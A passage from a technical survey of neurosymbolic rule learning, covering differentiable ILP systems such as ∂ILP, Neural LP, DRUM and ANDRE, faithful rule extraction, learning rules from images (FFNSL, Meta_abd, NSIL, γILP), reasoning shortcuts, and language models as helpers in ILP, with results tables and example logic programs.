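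With the product, ∂ILP solved 11 of 20 small tasks from every start, including list membership and finding cycles in a graph. It did worse on tasks with several invented predicates. It learned to recognize multiples of three from only 10% of starts. With clearer names for the predicates, one of its solutions is:

```
multiple(A) :- zero(A).
multiple(A) :- add3(B,A), multiple(B).
add3(A,B) :- succ(A,C), add2(C,B).
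add2(A,B) :- succ(A,C), succ(C,B).
```

This program is correct for every natural number, although the training data only went up to 6. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system about 100 times and keeping the result with the lowest training error. This makes a 10% success rate tolerable but multiplies the computation needed.

They also mislabelled a fixed share of the training examples in six tasks and measured the mean squared error on new data. A perfect program scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

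| Labels wrong | Less than | List member | Undirected edge | Connectedness | Predecessor | Son |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| 30% | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.425 | 0.400 |

So ∂ILP tolerates 10% noise well, and its tolerance beyond that depends on the task.

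Memory is the main obstacle, because ∂ILP stores a value for every possible atom, for every pair of rules, at every round of inference. The task with four points has 32 possible atoms, so ∂ILP stores 464 × 32 × 3, or about 45,000, values. With 1,000 points it would store about 2.8 billion, and the intermediate products need even more memory. A single three-argument relation over 1,000 points would add a billion atoms, which is why ∂ILP accepts at most two arguments. Evans and Grefenstette tried giving each rule its own weight, which would mean 66 weights here instead of 464, but this worked much less well. They also tried generating the templates automatically, which took a large cluster of machines.

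### Soft chains on knowledge graphs

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which avoids listing the rules. It builds on an earlier system, TensorLog, which applies rules by matrix multiplication, as Ławrynowicz and colleagues explain. Each relation becomes a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every entity. Multiplying the matrix for `lives` by the matrix for `language` gives, for each person and language, the number of countries that connect them. AnyBURL found the same chain of relations for Ed, who lives in the Netherlands and speaks Dutch.

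Neural LP does not know which tables to multiply, so at each step of the chain it uses a weighted mixture of all of them:

$$\Big(\sum_k a_k M_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k b_k M_k\Big)$$

Here M_k is the table for relation k, and a_k and b_k are its weights in the two positions. The weight of a rule is the product of the weights of its relations. A graph with 200 relations has 8 million chains of length three, but this scheme needs only about 600 weights, plus a few that allow shorter chains. On an artificial path-finding task in a 16 by 16 grid, Neural LP accurately learned rules with six to eight conditions. In its large comparison, AnyBURL learned rules with at most three conditions.

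Sharing weights between rules has a cost. Suppose that two correct rules define `aunt`:

```
aunt(X,Y) :- sister(X,A), parent(A,Y).
aunt(X,Y) :- wife(X,A), uncle(A,Y).
```

To represent both rules, Neural LP might give `sister` and `wife` weights of 0.5 in the first position, and `parent` and `uncle` weights of 0.5 in the second. Each correct rule then has a weight of 0.25, but so does `aunt(X,Y) :- wife(X,A), parent(A,Y)`, which wrongly labels many mothers as aunts of their own children. *DRUM* (2019) shows that this flaw is general. Among rules of maximum length, Neural LP's second-ranked rule must share a condition with its top-ranked rule. On family data, two of its top three rules for `wife` were wrong, as were two of its top three for `son`. The paper introduces a system, also called DRUM, that adds up the results of several separate sets of weights, so each set can represent a different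 rule.

Neural LP and DRUM train only on positive examples, as *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023) points out, so a bad rule loses weight only through competition with better ones. They also learn only chain-shaped rules. For example, they can't learn that a person who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen of it, because both conditions link the same pair of entities. Later systems, including *GLIDR* (2025), allow rules with other shapes.

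### ANDRE: attention instead of templates

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) starts from a list of possible conditions. For each condition in every rule, its network learns three probabilities: that the rule includes the condition, that it includes the negated condition, and that it leaves the condition out. Leaving a condition out amounts to giving it the value 1, which has no effect on an "and". With 20 possible conditions, a rule has about 3.5 billion possible bodies, but ANDRE needs only 60 weights to represent the choice.

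The other main change is to the "and". Products shrink quickly, so ten conditions that are each 0.9 true give only 0.35, and the corrections shrink as well. ANDRE uses attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the values themselves:

$$\text{and}(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \frac{\sum_j e^{-\beta x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{-\beta x_j}}$$

When β is large, the smallest value gets almost all the weight, so the result is close to the minimum. Ten values of 0.9 give 0.9. ANDRE's "or" reverses the sign and approximates the maximum. In an experiment by Sharifi and colleagues, replacing both with products reduced average accuracy from 92% to 76%. The right version depends on what the numbers mean. If erin's 0.9 and 0.8 are independent probabilities, the correct answer is their product, 0.72, but ANDRE's "and" would give about 0.8.

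Extra penalties during training push each choice towards a clear decision, keep the rules different from one another, and discourage malformed rules, such as one whose body omits a variable that appears in its head.

ANDRE learned correct programs for all ten of the standard small tasks that Sharifi and colleagues tried. It doesn't use templates, but a person still has to choose the list of conditions. For connectedness in a graph, the list had five entries, which leaves only 3⁵ = 243 possible bodies for a rule. ANDRE also has to convert the relations into a table first, with a row for each way of assigning values to the variables. This turned a set of 1,110 facts about countries into 1.8 million training rows.

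For the noise tests, Sharifi and colleagues generated conditions with values between 0 and 1, labelled the examples with a known program and flipped some of the labels. They compared ANDRE with DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner that uses products.

| Program to recover | Examples | Noise levels tested | ANDRE succeeded at | DFORL succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 200 | 10, 20, 25, 30% | 10, 20, 25% | 10% |
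| Two rules | 500 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45% | 5, 15, 25% | none |
| Three rules | 1,000 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25% | 5, 10, 15% | none |

ANDRE recovered the correct program in 9 of the 14 settings and DFORL in 1. DFORL's failures seem to come mainly from the uncertain inputs rather than the wrong labels, since it succeeded in only 2 of 14 similar tests without any label noise, where ANDRE succeeded in 11. Sharifi and colleagues did not include MaxSynth or any other symbolic learner in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent handles noise better than search.

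Their results on real data also need care, because high accuracy for the network as a whole evidently doesn't guarantee that each rule makes sense. On one of the Alzheimer's datasets, ANDRE scored 97%, far above MaxSynth's results on such data. But under one of its rules, `great_ne(X,Y)` holds whenever `great_ne(Y,X)` does not, and this rule alone scores 92%. The rule only helps someone who already knows the answer for the reversed pair. Eight of the ten rules listed for this task have the same accuracy, 76.09%, which is what they would score if they never applied to anything. In the task of predicting which professor advises which student, one rule requires a person's course level to be the same as another person's job title.

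### When the rules and the network disagree

A knowledge base needs rules, so the weights have to be converted back into rules. In the example with eight people like claire, r2 ended with a probability of 0.125. That is above ∂ILP's cut-off of 0.1, so the extracted program would contain r2 and imply that all eight people are happy, whereas the network assigns each of them a 12.5% probability of being happy.

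Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik analysed this problem for Neural LP in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022). They call extracted rules sound if the network predicts everything the rules derive, complete if the rules derive everything the network predicts, and faithful if they are both sound and complete on every possible set of facts.

Their main example, with names added here, concerns one chain:

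```
trusts(X,Z) :- knows(X,Y), knows(Y,Z).
```

The two conditions have weights of 1 and 0.5, and the network predicts a fact if its score exceeds 0.75. Suppose that ann knows bob and bob knows dan. The score for `trusts(ann,dan)` is 0.5, so the network does not predict it. If ann also knows carol, and carol knows dan, there are two paths from ann to dan and the score is 1, so the network predicts it. The score doubles because matrix multiplication counts the paths.

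Neural LP extracts a rule if the product of the rule's weights exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it extracts nothing here, which leaves the prediction about ann and dan unexplained. With a threshold of 0.4, it extracts the rule, but the rule also applies to people with only one acquaintance in common, for whom the network predicts nothing.

No other threshold or set of ordinary rules helps. Suppose some rules derive `trusts(ann,dan)` from the four facts about bob and carol. Ordinary rules cannot require two variables to stand for different people, so the derivation still works if bob and carol are the same person. But that leaves only one path, so the network makes no prediction. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are always sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold, but that no method can extract faithful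 ordinary rules from every Neural LP model.

The mismatch is large in practice. At matching thresholds, the extracted rules often derived less than 3% of the network's predictions on benchmarks from two graphs, FB15k-237 and NELL-995, and typically 5% to 30% on WN18RR. One reason is that the network adds up many small contributions, while few rules reached the threshold alone, because each rule's weight in these tests was a product of seven numbers, most below 0.5. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, found the same problem in DRUM, whose extracted rules derived less than 7% of its predictions.

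### Repairs

Tena Cucala and colleagues fix Neural LP by replacing its sums with maximums. Two paths of strength 0.5 then score 0.5 instead of 1. Because the network no longer counts paths, the usual extraction method gives rules that are faithful to it. The modified system predicted missing facts about as well as the original.

Wang and colleagues instead extend the language of the rules. A condition that two variables must differ is enough to express the example exactly:

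```
trusts(X,Z) :- knows(X,Y1), knows(Y1,Z),
               knows(X,Y2), knows(Y2,Z), Y1 \= Y2.
```

With such conditions, faithful rules exist for every DRUM model, but finding them can take exponential time, and the rules can be long and hard to read. A faster method finds sound rules that account for every prediction on a given set of facts. It took less than three minutes on each benchmark, but given new facts, the model can make predictions that these rules do not explain.

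Wang and colleagues also simplified DRUM in two ways. SMDRUM no longer counts paths but can still combine evidence from several different chains. MMDRUM uses only the strongest chain, so extracting faithful rules from it is easy. F1 scores on four of their 13 benchmarks show what this can cost:

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM | Neural LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
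| FB15k-237, version 1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 42.6 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 26.4 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 | 23.0 |

MMDRUM scored within two points of DRUM, or better, on eight of the 13. On the other five it lost between 6 and 54 points, so the loss from faithfulness ranges from none to very large.

The same question arises for graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites work showing that such networks often provably have no sound Datalog rules when they sum the information from neighbouring nodes. Networks can be restricted so that adding facts never removes a prediction. According to *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025), these restricted networks predict missing facts well and yield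 many sound rules.

Someone who only wants rules for a knowledge base can discard the network after training, and then it no longer matters whether the rules match it. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) describes a learner that extracts rules at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, checks each rule against the data, and keeps those that are right often enough. The network only supplies candidate rules, as AnyBURL's random walks do. The rules need their own test, because the network's accuracy doesn't measure theirs.

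### Search, guarantees and random starts

Gradient descent removes the need to test rules one by one, but much of the combinatorial burden remains in other forms. ∂ILP needs a lot of memory, ANDRE needs many table rows, and both need repeated runs. Neural LP avoids most of this burden by learning only rules that form chains. These systems also lack Popper's guarantee that if it finishes without finding a solution, its hypothesis space contains none. When ∂ILP fails, the user cannot tell whether the templates excluded the right program or the random initial weights were poor.

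Different starting points can also produce different rules, but this may matter less because many sets of rules lead to the same conclusions. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) count these overlaps in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*. In their example, a teacher catches one student cheating, and under each of ten possible rules, if one student cheats, a particular friend does too. There are 1,024 ways to choose among the ten rules, but they produce only 10 different groups of cheaters. With data on leading families of Florence, about a trillion sets of rules led to only 4,104 sets of conclusions.

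Tiwari and colleagues use this to learn from noisy labels without gradient descent. One learner discarded every set of conclusions that an example contradicted, and it lost the correct set in every run. Another gave each set a weight and lowered the weight after an error instead of discarding the set, and its total error stayed within the theoretical limit. This supports weighting hypotheses instead of eliminating them. It also suggests weighting sets of conclusions rather than weighting sets of rules as ∂ILP does, because weighting rules gives more initial weight to conclusions that many programs share.

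Agreement between programs can still be accidental, because their conclusions depend on the background facts. Suppose one run learns only that cheating spreads from B to A, and another learns that it also spreads from D to C. If the teacher catches B, both programs imply that A and B cheated. If the teacher catches D instead, only the second program implies that C cheated.

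## Learning rules from images and other raw data

All the learners described so far start from facts such as `lego_builder(alice)`, but a camera supplies only pixel values. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixel values. A learner could take each value as a background fact, but the pixels in a 7 vary from writer to writer, so no short rule about individual pixels separates the 7s from the 1s. Neural networks are good at telling digits apart, so systems that learn rules from images use a network to turn the pixels into symbols.

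There are two main designs. In the first, developers train the network on labelled images and then turn its outputs into facts, so someone has to label the digits. In the second, they train the network and learn the rules together, using only the labels of the final task. This avoids labelling the digits, but leaves the system without labels for what each symbol should mean.

### Turning a network's outputs into facts

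Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, follow the first design. In one of their tasks, the system has to learn what makes a Sudoku grid valid, from images of partly filled grids. Suppose that a 4 × 4 grid has the digits 2, 4 and 1 in its top row and a 3 in its third row. The network classifies each image, and the system writes each result as a fact that gives the row, the column and the digit. The top row becomes:

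```
digit(1,1,2).   digit(1,3,4).   digit(1,4,1).
```

The label for this grid is "valid". If the network misreads the 4 as a 1, the second fact becomes `digit(1,3,1)` and the top row contains two 1s. The correct rule, which forbids repeated digits in a row, would then classify the grid as invalid, even though the label is right.

Each grid has its own set of facts, so a misread digit spoils only one example, whereas the missing road link affected many. A learner that tolerates wrong labels can leave the spoiled example uncovered and accept the penalty.

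FFNSL sets each example's penalty from the network's confidence. If the four digits in a grid have confidences of 0.88, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.97, FFNSL takes the lowest, multiplies it by 100 and adds 1, which gives a penalty of 88. It then passes the example and its penalty to ILASP or FastLAS. Taking the minimum makes sense because one misread digit can make the whole example wrong, but it doesn't account for the number of digits. A grid with twenty digits, each at 0.87, also has a penalty of 88, although the chance that all twenty are right is about 6% if the errors are independent.

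### Accuracy on degraded images

To see how many misread images the learner could tolerate, Cunnington and colleagues altered a growing share of the training images in ways the network had not been trained on. They then tested the learned rules on correct facts, so that the results would reflect only the quality of the rules.

| Task | Alteration | Share altered before the rules became clearly worse |
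|---|---|---|
| Who wins a trick at cards | cards from other decks | about 90% |
| Valid 4 × 4 Sudoku grids | digits turned on their side | about 80% |
| Valid 9 × 9 Sudoku grids | digits turned on their side | about 95% |
| Crop yield, from photographs of leaves | changed colours | about 90% |
| Type of building, from photographs of rooms | blurred, recoloured and upside down | about 50% |

The card game shows how the correct rules can be learned even when a network misreads some cards. The winner is whoever plays the highest card of the suit that the first player led. The network can misread several of the four cards without changing who wins, so some examples remain correct by luck. The incorrect examples probably contradict each other too often to support any single false rule.

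Random forests and neural networks that learned from the same predictions needed about 100 times as much data to come close to FFNSL on the card game. But FFNSL's background knowledge already included the ranking of the cards and, in most of the Sudoku tests, the layout of the grid. When the researchers gave a random forest an input showing whether any digit was repeated in a row, column or block, it did about as well as FFNSL on the 9 × 9 grids. Much of FFNSL's advantage therefore came from being given a good description of the problem.

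The confidence weights did not always help. On a deck of Captain America cards, an ordinary network was right only 7% of the time, yet 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. Its mistakes therefore got almost the same weight as its correct readings, and in the card game its weights worked no better than a constant weight. A second network, trained to report low confidence on unfamiliar images, made only 10% of its predictions with such high confidence, and its weights clearly helped on the hardest deck. On the Sudoku grids, both networks' weights helped.

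Even with good rules, a system in use can give wrong answers if it misreads images. When Cunnington and colleagues also altered the test images, accuracy on the card game fell roughly in proportion to the share altered. Misreading can be a problem even with normal images when an answer depends on many of them. The ordinary network read 99.3% of unaltered Sudoku digits correctly, and the more cautious one 98.6%. If a grid has 30 digits and errors are independent, the first network would read the whole grid correctly about 80% of the time and the second about 66%.

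Hillerström and Burghouts gave Propper, the learner that accepts probabilistic facts, a harder test on real images. It had to learn the pattern "a vehicle on a bridge" from satellite photographs, some with over 100 small objects. An existing detector supplied the objects and their probabilities. Both the positive and the negative images contained vehicles and bridges, so Propper had to use the relation between them. It could learn programs from as few as eight examples and did better than both a graph neural network and ILP with yes-or-no facts. However, the pattern needs only a few conditions, and the detector could already recognize vehicles and bridges.

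### Learning to read and to add at the same time

Suppose a system receives sequences of unlabelled digit images, with each sequence labelled only with a number, such as 6 for images of 1, 2 and 3. It has to learn both to recognize the digits and to add them up. *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) presents Meta_abd, a system for such problems. It extends the method behind Metagol, so it uses metarules to search for programs. The background knowledge includes `add`, which replaces the first two numbers in a list with their sum; `mult`, which replaces them with their product; and `eq`, which returns the last remaining number.

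Meta_abd repeats the following steps:

1. It proposes a program, for example:

```
f(A,B) :- add(A,C), f(C,B).
f(A,B) :- eq(A,B).
```

2. It works backwards from the label. If this program is right, the three digits must add up to 6. Only 28 of the 1,000 possible readings do. This kind of reasoning, from a result to facts that would explain it, is called abduction.
3. It scores each remaining reading by multiplying the network's probabilities. Suppose that the network's best guesses are 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. They add up to 7, so Meta_abd rejects this reading. If the network gives a probability of 0.2 to the last digit being 3, the reading 1, 2, 3 scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. The reading 1, 1, 4 also adds up to 6, but it scores only 0.018 if the network gives the second digit a probability of 0.1 of being 1.
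4. It combines the scores over many examples, with a preference for short programs, and keeps the program and readings with the highest total score.
5. It trains the network on those readings as if they were labels. The third image now counts as an example of a 3, although the network's own guess was 4. Meta_abd then returns to step 1 with the improved network.

A single example may not settle which program is right, because 1, 2 and 3 give 6 whether they are added or multiplied, so other examples are needed. If images of 2 and 5 have the label 7, multiplication fits only if they are read as 1 and 7, and such readings become less probable as the network improves.

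The network's guesses are random at first, so the process can settle on a wrong combination. This happened more often with sums than with products, because three digits can add up to 6 in 28 ways but multiply to 6 in only nine, so a sum rules out fewer wrong guesses. Starting from a network trained on ten labelled images, one of each digit, raised the final accuracy on single digits in the addition task from 95.3% to 98.1%, even though that network was initially right only 20% to 35% of the time.

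Dai and Muggleton trained Meta_abd on 3,000 sequences of two to five digits and tested it on sequences of up to 100. Its sums of 100 digits were off by 6.6 on average. A recurrent neural network trained on the same data was off by about 450, roughly the size of the sums. The rule Meta_abd learned applies to lists of any length, so its only errors came from misread digits. DeepProbLog was given the correct program and only needed to train the network, but it did not finish the addition task within 72 hours.

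In another experiment, Meta_abd learned to sort images of digits without learning to identify the digits. Its neural network compared two images at a time, and nobody specified whether it should learn "greater than" or "less than". Meta_abd first learned what a sorted sequence is, from fewer than 20 examples, and then reused that definition to learn sorting. It put 92% of five-image sequences in the right order, compared with 88% for a neural sorting method. The learned program sorts by trying different orders until one is correct, so it would be far too slow for long lists.

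### NSIL: a network and an answer set learner in turn

Meta_abd trains its network on one reading per example, and that reading may be wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes NSIL, a system that uses every possible reading instead. If the current rule is addition and a pair of images is labelled 3, the possible readings are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, and NSIL trains the network to raise their total probability. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise each digit.

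After each round of training, NSIL relearns the rules by running ILASP or FastLAS on a new set of weighted examples. The weights depend on how often the system's final answers are right and how confident the network is.

Suppose the current rules are wrong and give the label 3 for three readings: 0 and 4, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. Only 5% of the images labelled 3 get the right answer. For those images, the network always outputs 1 and 2, with an average confidence of 75%. NSIL divides the 95% error rate among the three readings, so each gets a weight of about 32 as evidence against the current rules. The network's confidence adds a weight of 75 in favour of "1 and 2 give 3" and cancels the evidence against it. The evidence now favours rules that keep that result and change the other two.

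On the same addition data as Meta_abd, NSIL read the digits slightly better and made smaller errors on long sequences:

| | Meta_abd | Meta_abd with ten labelled images | NSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single digits | 95.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Average error, sums of 5 digits | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average error, sums of 10 digits | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Average error, sums of 100 digits | 6.59 | 4.71 | 3.96 |

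NSIL can also learn rules that Meta_abd cannot express, including rules with negation. In a task called Even9Plus, the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. NSIL learned:

```
result(X,Y,Z) :- even(X), Z = Y.
result(X,Y,Z) :- not even(X), plus_nine(Y,Z).
```

A harder task uses collections of sets, with an image for each element. The system has to decide whether some choice of at most two elements includes a member of every set. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete in general. Choosing 1 and 4 works for {1}, {1,3} and {4}, but no choice works for {1}, {2,3} and {4}. NSIL was trained with only yes-or-no labels, but the program it learned can also list all the choices that work.

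Cunnington and colleagues compared NSIL with two systems that had an easier job. NeurASP had the correct rules and only trained the network, while FFNSL had a network already trained on labelled images and only learned the rules. The accuracies are for the final answers:

| Task | Training examples | NSIL | NeurASP (rules given) | FFNSL (network given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 24,000 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
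| Adding two digits | 1,200 | 87.8% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Even9Plus | 24,000 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Even9Plus | 1,200 | 95.1% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Hitting set, digits | 1,502 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hitting set, clothes | 1,502 | 87.5% | 89.8% | 88.2% |

The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images that are harder to tell apart than digits. With enough data, learning both parts barely reduced accuracy. The reduction was larger with only 1,200 pairs to add.

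NSIL still needs a lot of prior information. The user must list the possible symbols, such as the digits 0 to 9, and choose the relations the rules may use. On the Even9Plus task, NSIL found the correct rules in eight minutes with a small vocabulary. With the largest vocabulary tested, which added more arithmetic operations and relations such as `plus_eight`, it took 16 hours.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

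In a variant of the hitting set task, the answer is always no if there are at least three sets and one of them contains element 1. On the pictures of clothes, NSIL's final accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.4%, but its accuracy on single images stayed at about 89%. Cunnington and colleagues explain that the network could get a correct "no" by misreading any of the images as element 1.

Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gets the final answers right but the symbols behind them wrong. Suppose each example has two images, each showing 0 or 1, and is labelled "yes" if both are 1. A network might read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the rule is fixed in advance, this swap produces wrong answers and training corrects it. If the system also learns the rule, it can learn "yes if neither is 1", and the two mistakes cancel out on every possible example.

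In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) do not count this swap as a shortcut, because the symbols still distinguish the same things and a person can rename them. That is reasonable for a system that works alone, but in a knowledge base somebody has to notice the swap before other rules use the symbol for 1 in its usual sense.

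Their main example is more harmful. The task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The network learns to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The learned rule then subtracts the second output from the first:

| Images | Correct answer (1 = odd) | Network's outputs | Fixed rule: is the sum odd? | Learned rule: first minus second |
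|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 3 (not in training) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the rule is fixed, the network's readings are wrong but the answers are still right, even for the new kind of pair. A system that learns the rule fits all the training data but fails on the new pair. The introduction *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the same example to distinguish ordinary shortcuts from joint ones, in which the concepts, the rules or both can be wrong.

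Learning the rule adds ambiguity. Suppose the training data include every pair of digits and the network assigns one of ten symbols to each digit. With the fixed rule, 19,531,250 assignments give perfect answers, but only one is correct. With a learned rule, any assignment works as long as no even digit shares a symbol with an odd one. About 834 million assignments meet this condition, and only 3.6 million of them simply rename the digits. More training pairs of the same kind would not reduce the number of assignments that work in either case.

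Shortcuts matter when someone uses the learned concepts for another purpose. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car must stop for both, so the confusion causes no errors in training. But if someone later adds a rule that ambulances may pass red lights, the system could also let an ambulance keep driving when pedestrians are in its way.

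### What reduces the ambiguity

A more informative task can rule out shortcuts. If the fixed rule is addition and the training data include pairs of identical digits, only one way of reading the images fits all the data, because two identical digits that add up to 4 must both be 2. This may partly explain why Meta_abd and NSIL recognize digits so well in their addition tasks. Their language biases also help by preventing the learner from writing an arbitrary table of answers for scrambled digits.

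The network's design also affects which shortcuts are possible. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that a network that processes both images together can satisfy the addition rule without recognizing either digit. For example, it could output 0 and 7 for every pair that adds up to 7. Processing each image separately prevents this, but other shortcuts can remain.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, but joint learning was supposed to avoid that work. Larger pretrained models can supply the labels with less effort, though not always reliably. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system must find the right concepts and rules. But in their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined. Remedies that work when the rules are fixed did not work well when the rules also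 had to be learned.

The learned rules were also often much simpler than the correct ones. This is a concern for ILP because many ILP systems are biased toward short programs. A system that also learns what its symbols mean may find a short program by merging concepts that should stay separate.

### Learning concepts that nobody has listed

NSIL starts with a list of symbols, whereas γILP, the system presented in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026), forms its own. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and γILP groups similar lists into clusters, each of which serves as a symbol. It learns the clusters and the rules together by gradient descent.

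In one set of tests, the facts were relations between unlabelled digit images, such as one image showing the successor of another. With ten clusters, γILP found complete rules for "predecessor", "odd", "even" and "less than". It found only part of the answer for multiples of three and of five, which need rules with at least four and six variables respectively. GPT-5 solved all six tasks from the images, even when random strings replaced the relation names.

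The second set of tests used Kandinsky patterns, which are simple pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. γILP had no relations to work with here, so it learned rules with nameless predicates. The researchers then showed a language model the objects in each cluster and asked what they had in common. For the pattern "contains something red", one cluster held red squares and another held red circles and triangles. The language model described both clusters, and the final rule combined the descriptions into "red".

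| Pattern | γILP | Vision transformer | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains something red | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Contains a triangle | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Two pairs | 75% | 63% | 46% |

Each pattern had 30 training images and 30 test images, and the figures are the best of ten runs. Random guessing would be expected to reach about 64% in the best of ten, so the figures are generous. Only the last of the three patterns depended on a relation between objects. It required two pairs of matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and the other with different colours. The final rule included only the second pair, so it also accepted some images that did not fit the pattern.

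Gao and colleagues describe NeurRL, a 2025 system that extends joint learning by learning rules from raw time series. Rader and Russo report that researchers have used pretraining to speed up Meta_abd, and have applied it to generating images under logical control.

The test images remain very simple. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pictures show one centred object on a plain background, and γILP separated the shapes in the Kandinsky patterns by extracting everything that was not grey. Rader and Russo likewise criticise work on neurosymbolic systems based on answer set programming because most of its datasets look nothing like real scenes. The satellite photographs, crops and rooms were more realistic, but in those experiments the network had learned its concepts beforehand.

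## Language models as rule learners and as helpers

In the tests of γILP, GPT-5 worked out all six of the digit relations directly from the images, without an ILP system. A language model can therefore do the learner's whole job, at least on small tasks. It can also do part of the work that ILP usually leaves to people, such as choosing the predicates, inventing a missing one or suggesting a possible shape for a rule. In these cases a symbolic learner still finds the rules and tests them against the examples.

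### Writing the language bias

Anyone who wants to run MaxSynth, the noise-tolerant learner, on a collection of written descriptions must first choose predicates, declare their types and turn every sentence into facts. Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, give this work to language models in three roles:

1. The Actor reads a small sample of the texts and writes a language bias. This names the predicate to learn and the predicates that conditions may use, with their types and directions, and limits the number of variables and conditions.
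2. The Critic looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, while ordinary code checks the syntax. The Actor then revises the bias, for up to five rounds.
3. The Translator turns each text into facts that use the chosen predicates.

One of their two tasks, SHOES, is to learn which shoes are suitable for business. From a sentence about an expensive black formal shoe, the Translator produces facts such as `expensive(shoe_001)` and `black(shoe_001)`. MaxSynth then learns the rules from these facts without further help from the language models. The other task is a version of Zendo, in which the rules depend on how pieces relate to each other. Yang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared their system with a method in which the language model writes a hypothesis as program code and revises it. The figures are accuracies on new examples:

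| Language model | SHOES, model writes code | SHOES, with MaxSynth | Zendo, model writes code | Zendo, with MaxSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 87.9% | 50.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.3% | 88.3% | 60.0% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 46.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | failed | 87.9% | failed | 80.0% |

MaxSynth was much better on Zendo and clearly worse on SHOES. Its preference for short programs may explain the SHOES result. One of the true rules requires a shoe to be black, leather, formal and expensive, but the rule in the paper's sample output requires only that it be formal and expensive. Dropping two conditions shortens the rule by two literals, and the 80 training examples may include too few red or canvas formal shoes for the shorter rule's errors to outweigh that reduction.

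The choice of language model hardly mattered with MaxSynth, but a third method, in which the model states its hypothesis in English and applies it itself, scored anywhere from 47% to 83%. Raising the noise from 0 to 20% lowered the scores of both MaxSynth and the code-writing method. The English hypotheses were steadier but still less accurate at high noise.

The tests were small, with only 20 examples in each of three runs. The texts were also easy to translate because Yang and colleagues had generated them from logical facts using fixed sentence templates. A real product review may not mention the material at all.

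### Inventing predicates

The Actor can only name properties that the texts describe. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, use language models to invent predicates for patterns that no text mentions. Their system has to learn nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush, when the facts give only the suit and rank of each card. It works in four steps:

1. Aleph does a quick search on a sample of the examples. If it finds nothing better than restating single examples, the system asks for a new predicate.
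2. The language model sees five positive and two negative examples and proposes a predicate with a Prolog definition.
3. Prolog runs the definition. If it fails, the model gets the error message. If it works, the model gets the results for the positive and negative examples side by side and can revise the predicate. There are at most three rounds.
4. Aleph learns a rule with the new predicate. Useful predicates and rules go into a pool for later tasks.

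In one attempt at "one pair", the model first proposed a test for two cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that many negative examples passed it too. The model then asked for the suit and rank of every card, and the repeated ranks in the positive examples became visible. A successful run on this task produced:

```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H,C1), exist_card(H,C2), C1 \= C2,
                         rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
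one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

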